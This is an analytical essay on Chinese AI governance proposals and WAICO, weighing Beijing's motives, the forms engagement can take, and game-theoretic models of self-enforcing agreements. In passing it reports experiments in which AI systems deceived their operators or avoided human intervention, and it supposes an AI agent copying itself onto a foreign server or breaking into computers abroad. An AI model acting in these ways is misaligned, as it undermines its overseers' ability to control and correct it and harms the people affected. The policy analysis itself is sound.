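# Whether China's self-interest undermines the value of engaging with its AI governance proposals

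## What has China proposed, and what does engaging with it mean?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards and institutions through which governments try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of it is national, but since October 2023 the Chinese government has made a series of proposals for governing AI internationally. In July 2026 it launched an intergovernmental organisation for this purpose, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.

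Many analysts think that Beijing does this largely out of self-interest, to gain influence over other countries, win markets for its companies and be seen as a responsible power. Part of that ambition is what Chinese foreign policy calls discourse power (*huayuquan*), the ability to set the terms in which people discuss an issue and so shape the rules that follow. People disagree about whether such a motive, if real, gives other governments a reason not to engage. The dispute is harder to follow because "engagement" can mean any official dealing with a Chinese AI proposal, from sending a delegation to a conference to joining WAICO as a full member.

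### From a statement of principles to a treaty

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing summit of the Belt and Road, China's programme of lending and construction abroad. The Initiative is a short, non-binding statement of principles. In its passages on safety, China asked governments to test AI systems and manage them by level of risk, to keep AI under human control at all times, and to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals.

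Hopes for cooperation with China rest mostly on two dangers in that list. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Non-state misuse means that criminals, terrorists or other private actors use AI to cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

Much of the rest of the Initiative is about power between states. China objected to exclusive groupings, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, while the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It wanted a larger voice for developing countries and supported UN talks on a new international AI institution. It also asked suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they export to. That request is close to cyber sovereignty, a principle China promotes, under which each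 state may control the networks and information within its borders. Such language may appeal to small countries that want protection against foreign interference, and worry dissidents who think it permits censorship.

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, which means training, equipment and advice that help a country build and govern AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote and with American support, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution recommends but does not require that richer states help poorer ones share in the technology, and it covers only non-military uses.

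China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, during the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of the plan's thirteen points deal with development, including computing infrastructure, data, open-source software, industrial uses, energy consumption, and common standards. One point deals with safety. In it, Beijing proposed risk testing, sharing information about threats, and joint emergency response. Beijing also backed UN projects in the plan, including an international scientific panel on AI.

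On the same day, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Beijing said it wanted to practise multilateralism and answer a call from the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) to narrow the digital divide. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, endorsed the idea in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

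Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It is independent in that it is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

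WAICO's listed functions are narrower than its broad aims. The RCC, a communications body to which six of the signatories belong, lists three in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source development. Citing the treaty text, the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik adds in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that any state may join and that WAICO may deal only with civilian uses of AI. Members are to settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

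Xi opened the 2026 conference in Shanghai the next day with a speech that brought these themes together. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, he wanted AI to stay secure and controllable, and he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Safety has been in the Chinese texts since 2023, but Xi's specific pledges were about development. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union, and bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries.

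### Is the treaty in force?

WAICO's official count of 38 founding members is based on signatures. A state that signs a treaty of this kind endorses the text and agrees not to defeat its purpose. It takes on the full obligations only after its own legislature or government has approved the text and it has notified the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's records (for WAICO, China's). The treaty normally takes effect only when a certain number of states have completed these steps.

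Eight more countries signed the agreement within about two weeks of the original 29, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Sytnik records that by 12 August the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was speaking of 38 signatories, none of them from the G7 or the European Union. She adds that many had yet to complete ratification.

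China ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) on 6 November 2026, through a one-sentence decision of the Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and promised to keep working to get the organisation running (Cao and Sun, Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Nearly four months after the ceremony, WAICO therefore had 38 founding members and one ratification.

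Russia came next, or soon after. On 18 November the state news channel Vesti reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a resolution accepting the agreement, and that the Russian foreign ministry was to notify Beijing.

The treaty's effective date is less certain. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business news site Klerk, gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement enters into force. But it gives the same date for the Russian government's resolution, which takes effect under domestic law, and the writer may have confused the two. The claim that WAICO's founding agreement is in force remains unconfirmed without a notice from China, the treaty's depositary, or a list of ratifications to compare with the number the treaty requires.

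There is similar doubt about the organisation's first meeting. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing but doesn't give its date or any decision taken there. Iranian officials at the meeting proposed a department for AI ethics, asked for affordable access to computing power and models, and condemned the military use of AI, which is outside WAICO's civilian remit. The newspaper is careless with dates. It says that Iran signed on 16 July and also that it joined in August, whereas CCTV News reported the signing on 31 July.

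The meeting may have been a formal session of WAICO's governing council, but a preparatory gathering of signatories seems more likely. On 3 November, a Chinese planning official said that China was still working to make the body operational (Yicai, *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程*, 2026). WAICO therefore has a treaty, a host and signatories, but it has done almost nothing that a government deciding how to respond could judge it by.

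### Six ways to engage

Attending a forum is the lightest form of engagement. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the July 2026 conference, while 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement. Thailand's prime minister, for example, spoke at the conference about cyber fraud and human trafficking, but Thailand was not among the first signatories listed in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). A delegation hears what others want and meets people it may need later. In return, it adds to the size of the event and appears in the photographs, but it doesn't have to attend again the following year.

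Signing a declaration goes further, because a government endorses specific wording. Even if the text contains no enforceable commitments, other governments can quote it back at the signatory for years. Co-sponsoring the 2024 General Assembly resolution was this kind of engagement. The signatory gains a public standard to which it can try to hold China as well.

In expert exchanges, scientists and technical officials compare methods, such as ways to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. These exchanges need no joint statement and draw little publicity, so they give little prestige to anyone. The risk is instead that a method for finding a dangerous capability may also teach the other side how to build or exploit one.

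In bilateral talks, two governments negotiate directly on an agenda both must accept. Kommersant's *Шанхайская симфония* (2026) reported in July that Washington and Beijing planned high-level consultations on the safety of the most advanced models, and in September the two agreed on a regular AI dialogue. Such talks can cover matters that no large forum would take up, such as whom to call when an AI system does something dangerous across a border. They also give each side something to withhold when relations sour over trade or Taiwan, and they exclude every other country.

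An observer at an international organisation can usually follow its meetings without a vote or a member's duties. Bangladesh chose this status at WAICO, according to Sytnik. The status appeals to a hesitant government because it can learn about standards and projects early. But the government has little formal power to change them, and its presence still helps the organisation present itself as a global body.

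Joining WAICO commits a government more than any other form of engagement. A member gets a vote and a claim on whatever training and technology the organisation provides, but it also owes annual contributions and is associated with decisions it may have opposed. A government can leave a treaty, but doing so is public and harms diplomatic relations, unlike skipping a conference.

This order reflects the level of political and legal commitment, not necessarily usefulness. Two governments that agree on an emergency telephone line might do more to guard against loss of control of AI than thirty that join a technical standards organisation. So even if joining WAICO is unwise, talks with Chinese officials may not be, and a successful exchange between scientists would be poor evidence for joining.

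### The two arguments

Opponents of engagement start with what Beijing stands to gain. If China makes its proposals to gain discourse power, every government that takes part adds to that power, whatever its own aims. Signing a joint text or joining a Chinese-led forum can make an authoritarian government and its norms, including cyber sovereignty, more acceptable, a harm analysts call a legitimization cost. Opponents also worry about China setting the agenda by deciding which questions a body takes up, in what order and on whose draft. LB.ua's *Китай просуває власну модель управління ШІ через нову міжнародну організацію СЗРУ* (2026) reports that, after the Shanghai signing, Ukraine's foreign intelligence service concluded that Beijing wants to turn access to Chinese AI into an instrument of long-term influence and to entrench its own approach to regulation in member countries without open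 pressure. Opponents consider the promised benefits unreliable too, since a government that cooperates for advantage will stop when the advantage ends.

Supporters of engagement reply that the dangers of AI do not depend on China's motives. An AI system that escapes human control, or a terrorist group with a capable model, could hurt China as badly as any other country, so even a selfish government has reason to prevent that. Governments seldom act abroad without some interest of their own, and refusing to deal with self-interested partners would leave almost nobody to deal with. Fairness is another argument for engagement. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports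 that he also called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. Supporters can accept that China wants influence. They would judge each Chinese offer by what the other party gains and gives up, and by whether China would have its own reasons to keep the agreement.

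## What does China want from its AI governance proposals?

The case against engagement starts from the claim that China acts for its own advantage, which is almost certainly true. Analysts have suggested at least five such advantages: discourse power, a bloc of supporters at the United Nations, foreign users for Chinese AI, relief from US technology controls, and protection from AI risks that threaten China itself. Some of these should worry other governments, but most governments also want protection from dangerous AI. The evidence that China seeks each advantage is uneven. Chinese leaders publicly complain about technology controls, whereas the UN bloc is mostly a forecast by foreign analysts.

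### China's own account

Beijing presents its proposals as a service to other countries. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called China a "responsible major country" that provides "international public goods" in AI, and urged countries not to create a "new historical injustice". Economists call something a public good if everyone can use it without using it up, like the light from a lighthouse. Chinese officials use the term more loosely to describe open-source models, training courses and WAICO.

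Xue and Chen (2026) published *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Xue Lan is a dean at Tsinghua University, and Chen Ying works at a state research centre for Xi Jinping Thought. They argue that only a handful of countries can build the most advanced models, and that the rest may end up as mere suppliers of raw data. They cite the International Monetary Fund's AI readiness index, which in April 2024 stood at 0.68 for developed countries and 0.32 for low-income ones. Open-source models let a poor country adapt existing technology instead of inventing its own.

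Xue and Chen also raise a safety problem that no government can deal with alone. Many AI applications rely on similar underlying models, so a single flaw could cause failures in many countries at once. Xue and Chen accuse "certain countries" of using AI governance to protect their technological lead.

Much of this is reasonable. The gap between rich and poor countries is real, and a hospital that can't afford an American model may gain from a free Chinese one whatever Beijing's reasons for supporting it. The account also leaves room for self-interest, since Xi himself speaks of "win-win" cooperation. But Xue and Chen leave out the dependence on Chinese suppliers that may follow. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, comes closer to addressing this problem. It argues that cooperation should build up local computing, data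 and safety testing, and should avoid "new forms of technological dependency".

### Influence over rules, and votes at the UN

Chinese government scholars divide discourse power into a "power to speak" and a "power to be heard", according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2022). A state first sets out a view of how the world should work, then gets other states to hear and accept that view until it shapes the norms and technical standards they all use. Xi's speech fits this description, since he asked countries to align their AI strategies, rules and standards, and to agree on a global framework "at an early date".

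Some Chinese scholars openly describe influence as a goal of AI cooperation. In a Fudan report on AI cooperation among the BRICS group of emerging economies, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list a "discourse need" to strengthen and extend global influence among the motives for cooperating. They mean BRICS as a whole, but China is its largest economy. Jiang and Zhang (2026) describe Japan's AI diplomacy in similar terms, including its habit of preparing draft texts for international talks. These scholars treat seeking influence through rules as ordinary behaviour for a state.

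Foreign critics worry about what China would do with the influence. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing used to gain influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as telecoms networks and facial recognition systems, but now also tries to reshape norms and institutions. Basu calls these "two sides of the same coin": exports add to China's material power, and diplomacy makes its state-centred approach to technology look legitimate.

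Basu cites the internet as a precedent. In the 1990s China had to accept an open internet that the United States had promoted, and few countries wanted to copy Chinese censorship. Today even democracies such as India and Indonesia sometimes block content or shut down networks. But this history only partly supports his argument, because he attributes the spread of such controls mainly to domestic politics. He also doubts that developing countries will adopt China's vision wholesale. In May 2026 he wrote that they had not backed the new institution Beijing proposed, but two months later 29 governments signed the WAICO treaty. Their signatures show an interest in what WAICO might provide, but they don't show agreement with Beijing about censorship.

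The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* goes further than Basu and treats the diplomacy as part of a Party effort to tighten its control at home and expand authoritarianism abroad. The domestic part of this claim is easier to support, because governments that accept cyber sovereignty have less ground for criticising China, even if they censor nothing themselves.

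Several analysts expect China to turn its partners into a bloc at the UN. Basu points to the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China co-chairs with Zambia and which includes eighty countries and UN entities. He thinks China will use WAICO to reach agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. China clearly favors the UN. Mok (2025) notes in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* that Beijing wants AI standards to come from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, where governments would lead and companies and civil society would have little say. But the bloc is still a prediction. The best evidence for it would be WAICO members voting with China on AI questions against their own interests.

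### Norms or technology?

Commercial aims are easier to find in official documents. On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, and other departments published a plan for international AI cooperation. China's State Council (2026) lists wider access to computing services, sharing of open-source AI and greater use of AI in industry among the plan's aims. Chinese companies could supply much of this. The NDRC did not mention WAICO in the plan, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

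In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls WAICO a way of pushing developing countries towards the Chinese "stack", the chips, cloud services and models that work together. She sees a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on this technology. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would attract little support without popular models like this one, and that their spread abroad strengthens China's claim to write the rules.

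The experts polled by CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, for *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) disagreed about which of these matters more. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, considers WAICO chiefly a way to spread norms. He argues that an institution shapes what governments regard as good practice when it convenes them, trains their officials and sets standards. WAICO can do this without replacing existing forums, because its members can bring Chinese approaches into more influential bodies.

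Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a container for activities that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks that reading it as a norm-setting body may be "the wrong starting point". In her view, it may help China by widening its circle of partners, building steady support for its UN positions and opening channels for Chinese AI. Norms and standards might then spread with Chinese models and infrastructure, without anyone signing a declaration.

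Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, thinks China's main aim is to make its open-weight models the global default and to weaken the pricing power of American companies. She also thinks this plan has a flaw, because developers can't charge much for models that anyone can run for free, and Chinese developers already compete so fiercely that their profits are thin. "Markets" may therefore be a slightly misleading name for the motive, since for now China gains users and leverage more than money.

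Beijing's promises so far fit Blablová's reading better than Caster's. In Shanghai, Xi pledged training and technology, and rules and standards are only one of eight areas in the NDRC's plan. But Caster also expects norms to spread partly through the training of foreign officials, which Blablová would count as distributing capability. The contents of WAICO's courses and the technical requirements attached to its projects may therefore show more about Chinese influence than any document its members sign.

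### Chips and dangerous AI

Beijing is fairly open about wanting relief from US technology controls. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* describes Xi's Shanghai remark about national security as "a clear rebuke of American policy". Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China’s Strategy for Global AI Governance*, trace the grievance to 2015, when the United States barred Intel and other companies from supplying advanced chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories. Later restrictions also covered Dutch chip-making equipment. They conclude that overcoming these constraints and the isolation that came with them became a practical goal of China's AI diplomacy.

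Chinese scholars make the same complaint. In *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, an interview published in translation by Tracking People's Daily, Xue blames technological blockades for destroying the trust that cooperation needs. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* reports that two other academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, see AI leadership as a tool of American hegemony.

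WAICO can't do much about the controls directly, because the US and Dutch governments that impose them have not joined. It might help China indirectly by finding other partners and making the controls look unfair to poorer countries. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that many Chinese experts recommend turning to the Global South because they have found the West an unwilling partner.

Evidence that China also wants to reduce AI risks is newer and harder to interpret. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that the Shanghai speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a danger specific to AI. Xue and Chen describe experiments in which AI systems deceived their operators or tried to avoid human intervention. But "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Chatham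 House thinks that in practice "human control" means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", as Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out, so the same sentence can refer to a malfunctioning model or a threat to the state.

In comments for DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers two explanations for the new emphasis. The first is that Chinese models are now close to the most advanced in the world, which makes their dangers more immediate for Beijing. The second is that a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares others' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on developers of general-purpose models.

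### Why the motives are hard to read

Several of these motives can lie behind the same act. When a Chinese company gives away a capable model, poor countries get something useful, American competitors lose customers, and Beijing can cite the release as proof of its generosity. An observer can't tell from the release alone which result mattered most to the people who approved it, and those people may have disagreed.

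"China" also refers to many organisations. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) describes two plans released at the Shanghai conference. The NDRC's plan dealt largely with development, computing power and standards, while the other, produced under the guidance of the industry ministry, dealt with ethics. The Cyberspace Administration had its own initiative on AI agents, and the foreign minister signed the WAICO treaty. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call Chinese AI policymaking "highly contested", with many actors involved despite the central government's influence. An engineer working on safety tests, a planner looking for export markets and a diplomat collecting signatures can support the same proposal for different reasons.

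Public texts like the 2025 Action Plan and the *People's Daily* article are written for particular audiences, so they are good evidence of how Beijing wants people to see it, but not conclusive evidence of what the leadership privately cares about. Mok regards the Action Plan as a document for "external, international consumption" and says that China's harder competitive strategy is in its other planning papers. The *People's Daily* article also serves readers at home, who learn from it how to interpret Xi's speech.

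Foreign analysts bring their own assumptions to the question of what China wants. The study *State, Society, and Market* criticises a body of writing that ignores whatever the "ulterior motives" of an authoritarian state cannot explain. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also noticed that foreigners tended either to dismiss China's domestic AI rules as meaningless or to use them as a prop in their own political arguments. A theory of Chinese motives can easily become impossible to disprove, as when analysts say Beijing wants prestige if it signs a safety agreement and doesn't care about safety if it refuses.

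### Conduct that would separate prestige from safety

Hosting conferences, signing declarations and offering training do not show whether China wants only prestige or also fears dangerous AI. These acts are fairly cheap and highly visible, so a government would do them in either case. Better evidence would come from acts that reduce danger but require China to spend money, give up some secrecy or accept some damage to its reputation.

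Inspection is probably the clearest example. Beijing could let foreign or international experts test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before release and publish what they find. Some results would be embarrassing for China. Blablová mentions studies in which leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety restrictions. WAICO, as founded, would not subject China to such inspections. Sytnik points out that its treaty provides for no permanent, independent body of scientific and technical experts, even though WAICO is supposed to help coordinate standards. If China proposed such a body and let it inspect Chinese companies first, that would be strong evidence that China wants safety as well as international standing.

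Reporting incidents would be another good sign that China is serious about safety. If a Chinese AI agent broke into computers abroad and Beijing promptly told the affected government how it had happened, the admission would somewhat damage China's credibility as a supplier of safe technology. A confidential report would be even more convincing than a public one, since China would get no public praise for it.

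China might also give up some of the influence that its open models bring. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. China would lose users abroad if it restricted downloads. It might accept that loss for the sake of safety, but Arcesati warns that the motive could instead be fear of losing valuable know-how. The details of any rule would help show which motive was behind it. A rule against dangerous models should depend on test results and apply to Chinese users too, whereas a rule to protect know-how could block foreigners and leave the same model freely available in China. Arcesati would also watch whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

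Invitations are weaker evidence of China's aims. In November 2026 China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, said that Beijing would welcome the United States into WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. American membership would dilute China's influence there, so the offer is still some evidence. But Beijing risks little by inviting a rival that will probably refuse, and a refusal would make China look more cooperative than the United States.

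Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, suggests a Taiwanese project as a hard test of Beijing's claim to respect other countries' choices. Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Xi says AI should not erode the diversity of cultures, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

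All these tests are more informative when China passes them than when it fails. If Beijing accepted intrusive inspection, a wish for prestige alone would be a poor explanation. But it might refuse even if it feared AI, since it would still have reasons to keep a rival's experts away from its best models.

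## Does it matter why a government cooperates?

Many supporters of engagement think outsiders can ignore Beijing's motives, which would be convenient because those motives are hard to discern. In their view, an agreement's value depends on what the parties do under it compared with what they would have done otherwise. If Beijing warned its neighbours about a runaway AI agent only to protect the reputation of Chinese software, the warning would be just as useful to them.

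This argument separates the motive for an agreement from its value, as does much of international relations theory. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) asked how egoists can come to cooperate with no authority above them. He assumed self-interest because it is the difficult case. His assumption allows a state's self-interest to include concern for its friends, and rules out only that such concern settles every conflict.

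Robert Keohane and his realist critics both assume that states are self-interested, but they disagree about how much such states can cooperate. Realists think that fear for their own security keeps states from cooperating much. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco quotes Keohane, who said he began with "similar premises about motivations" and tried to show that realists were too pessimistic.

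So selfishness alone is a poor reason to refuse an agreement. But selfish governments want different things, and it matters a good deal what China wants.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

No court or police force can make a great power keep its word. An agreement between great powers therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Two simple games help show when this is possible. In both, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating could mean testing powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before using them, as agreed, and defecting could mean skipping the tests to save time.

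The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the main reason to leave is fear that somebody else will. Jervis adds that a hunter who voices this fear makes things worse, because the others start to doubt him.

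In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both inform than if they both keep quiet. The game differs from the stag hunt only in how a player ranks the top two outcomes.

| Outcome for one government | Rank in the stag hunt | Rank in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
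| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 2 |
| It cheats and the other side keeps the agreement | 2 | 1 |
| Both cheat | 3 | 3 |
| It keeps the agreement and the other side cheats | 4 | 4 |

A government in a stag hunt would test its models even if it could cheat unnoticed, as long as it expected the other side to test too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would most like to race ahead while the other side slowed down for tests.

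A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but can have one if the game is repeated. In Axelrod's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. Suppose that after every round there is a 50% chance of another, so the players can expect two rounds on average, and that if either player defects, the other will defect in every later round. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 6 points. Defecting from the start also earns an average of 6, with 5 points in the first round and an average of 1 point afterward. If the chance of another round is higher than 50%, a selfish player does better by cooperating.

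However, the players must not know which round is last. If they did, they would have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Axelrod tested this reasoning by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. The simplest of the fourteen entries, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with sixty-two entries. In an article he adapted from the book, Axelrod concluded that cooperation depends less on trust than on "the durability of the relationship". Even enemy soldiers in the trenches of the First World War often held their fire, because the same units faced each other for long periods and could retaliate.

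China and the United States will have to deal with each other for the foreseeable future, which should help them cooperate. But while a soldier in a trench knew very quickly whether the other side had started shooting, a government may not know for months, or ever, that another country has skipped a safety test.

### Catching a cheat in time

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, worked out how quickly the parties need to discover cheating. In his model, two states share a benefit of 1 a year, and a state that keeps the agreement receives a share, *z*. If it cheats, it gets a larger amount, *a*, until the other side notices and responds, which takes Δ years. Cooperation then ends for good and the state loses *c* a year. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less the state cares about later years than about this one. It has no reason to cheat if

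*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Both states have to meet this condition, each with its own share of the benefit.

The agreement is easier to keep when states are patient, detect cheating quickly, gain little from it, would lose a lot if the agreement broke down, and split the benefits equally. For example, suppose *a* = 2, *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, which are invented values for a rather impatient state. If that state gets half the benefit, it will keep the agreement as long as the other side can catch it cheating within about 1.4 years. If its share is only 0.2, the other side has to catch it within about one year. A deal that gives China very little may therefore be weaker than one that gives it a fair share, even if the lopsided deal looks better for everyone else.

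AI seems to be a hard case on several of these counts. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a country that builds fewer nuclear weapons can spend the money on something useful. A country that holds back its most capable AI models may also give up new medicines, scientific discoveries and great wealth, so it has a stronger temptation to cheat. They also note that if both countries promised to share their best models, either could secretly develop a better one and hand over an inferior version.

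The proposed solution is a joint laboratory with the best researchers and the most computing power in the world, so that neither country would fall behind the other. The argument appeals only to self-interest, since each country would give up a chance of dominance to avoid the risk of being dominated. But I doubt the laboratory would solve the problem of secrecy, because each government would still need to know that the other was not keeping its best people and chips for a project at home.

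Jervis suggests two modest remedies. Inspection gives each side some warning of cheating, although it can't guarantee what the other side will want later. The parties can also break one large exchange into many small ones, so that a state that is cheated loses little and the cheat gives up all the later exchanges for a minor gain.

Fearon's model also covers how states bargain over which agreement to adopt. He finds that they bargain harder when they expect the agreement to last, because they will benefit from better terms for longer. One would expect any patient government to try to shape the founding rules of a permanent institution like WAICO, so China's efforts to do so don't show that it intends to break those rules.

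A government that agrees easily may be less likely to comply than one that bargains hard. If nobody can enforce a text, a state has little reason to argue over it and can accept the other side's terms "with no intention of observing the agreement". Dozens of governments may approve a declaration quickly because none of them expects it to constrain them. This applies to Western signatories as much as to China.

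### Where motive comes back in

Motive still matters in game theory, because the payoffs reflect what each side wants. To say whether China is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, an analyst must first judge whether Beijing would rather have both sides test their models or be the only one to skip the tests. Fearon complains that most of the work in this kind of theory goes into arguing about such preferences. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* is more sceptical, and argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problems they are meant to explain.

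China's motives matter most where nobody can check what it does. An agreement might require tests of every powerful AI model, including those that companies use only internally. Outsiders can examine a model after its release, but they can't see what is running in a private data centre. A government that wants to look responsible therefore has a reason to test the public models and neglect the internal ones, while one that fears losing control of AI has a reason to test both, since an internal model may escape too.

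Good inspection shrinks this difference. A government that cares strongly about its reputation may even be unusually careful to avoid getting caught. And fear of AI doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a frightened government in a stag hunt will still cheat if it thinks the other side is cheating.

Motive also matters when an agreement doesn't clearly cover what happened. Fearon observes that unforeseen events can make it unclear what counts as breaking an agreement, and AI produces many such events. Suppose two governments promise to tell each other when an AI system causes serious harm across the border. An AI agent then copies itself onto a server in the other country and does nothing else. A government that wants both countries to learn from such accidents would report it, while one that wants a clean record could say that no harm had occurred. Neither would clearly have broken its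 promise. WAICO's treaty has no compulsory arbitration, so nobody there could impose an answer.

Another disadvantage of prestige as a motive is that much of it comes early. A government gets the ceremony and favourable headlines when it signs, but inspections and delays to its own companies go on for years. If it wanted only prestige, it may soon have little reason to continue. A government that wants protection from dangerous AI has more reason to stay, because it gets some of that protection every year.

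But China would lose some of the standing it had gained if it formally withdrew, so quiet neglect seems more likely. Officials might answer requests late or send junior people to meetings. Other governments could reduce this risk by holding back some of the prestige, for instance by scheduling a leaders' summit only after the first inspections. They can't remove it. As Jervis notes, even leaders who sincerely support an arrangement cannot bind their successors to it.

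Governments also misjudge each other's motives, and Jervis gives examples of too much suspicion and too much trust. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that only an aggressor had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviets were aggressors. In the 1930s the British government made the opposite mistake and treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Any policy that depends on analysts judging Beijing's motives correctly is therefore fragile.

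### What if China gains more?

In the argument so far, each government cares only about its own gains. Realists think governments also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals, because no higher authority protects states from each other and a partner may later use its new strength against them. Grieco, whom Lieshout quotes, argued that a state will stay out of an arrangement, quit it or commit very little to it if it thinks its partners are gaining more, even if it would itself gain a lot.

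Suppose a shared method of safety testing let American companies release new models two months sooner and Chinese companies four months sooner. Both countries would benefit, but Washington might still reject it because the American lead would shrink. This objection holds even if China has no bad intentions now, as long as Washington can't rule them out later.

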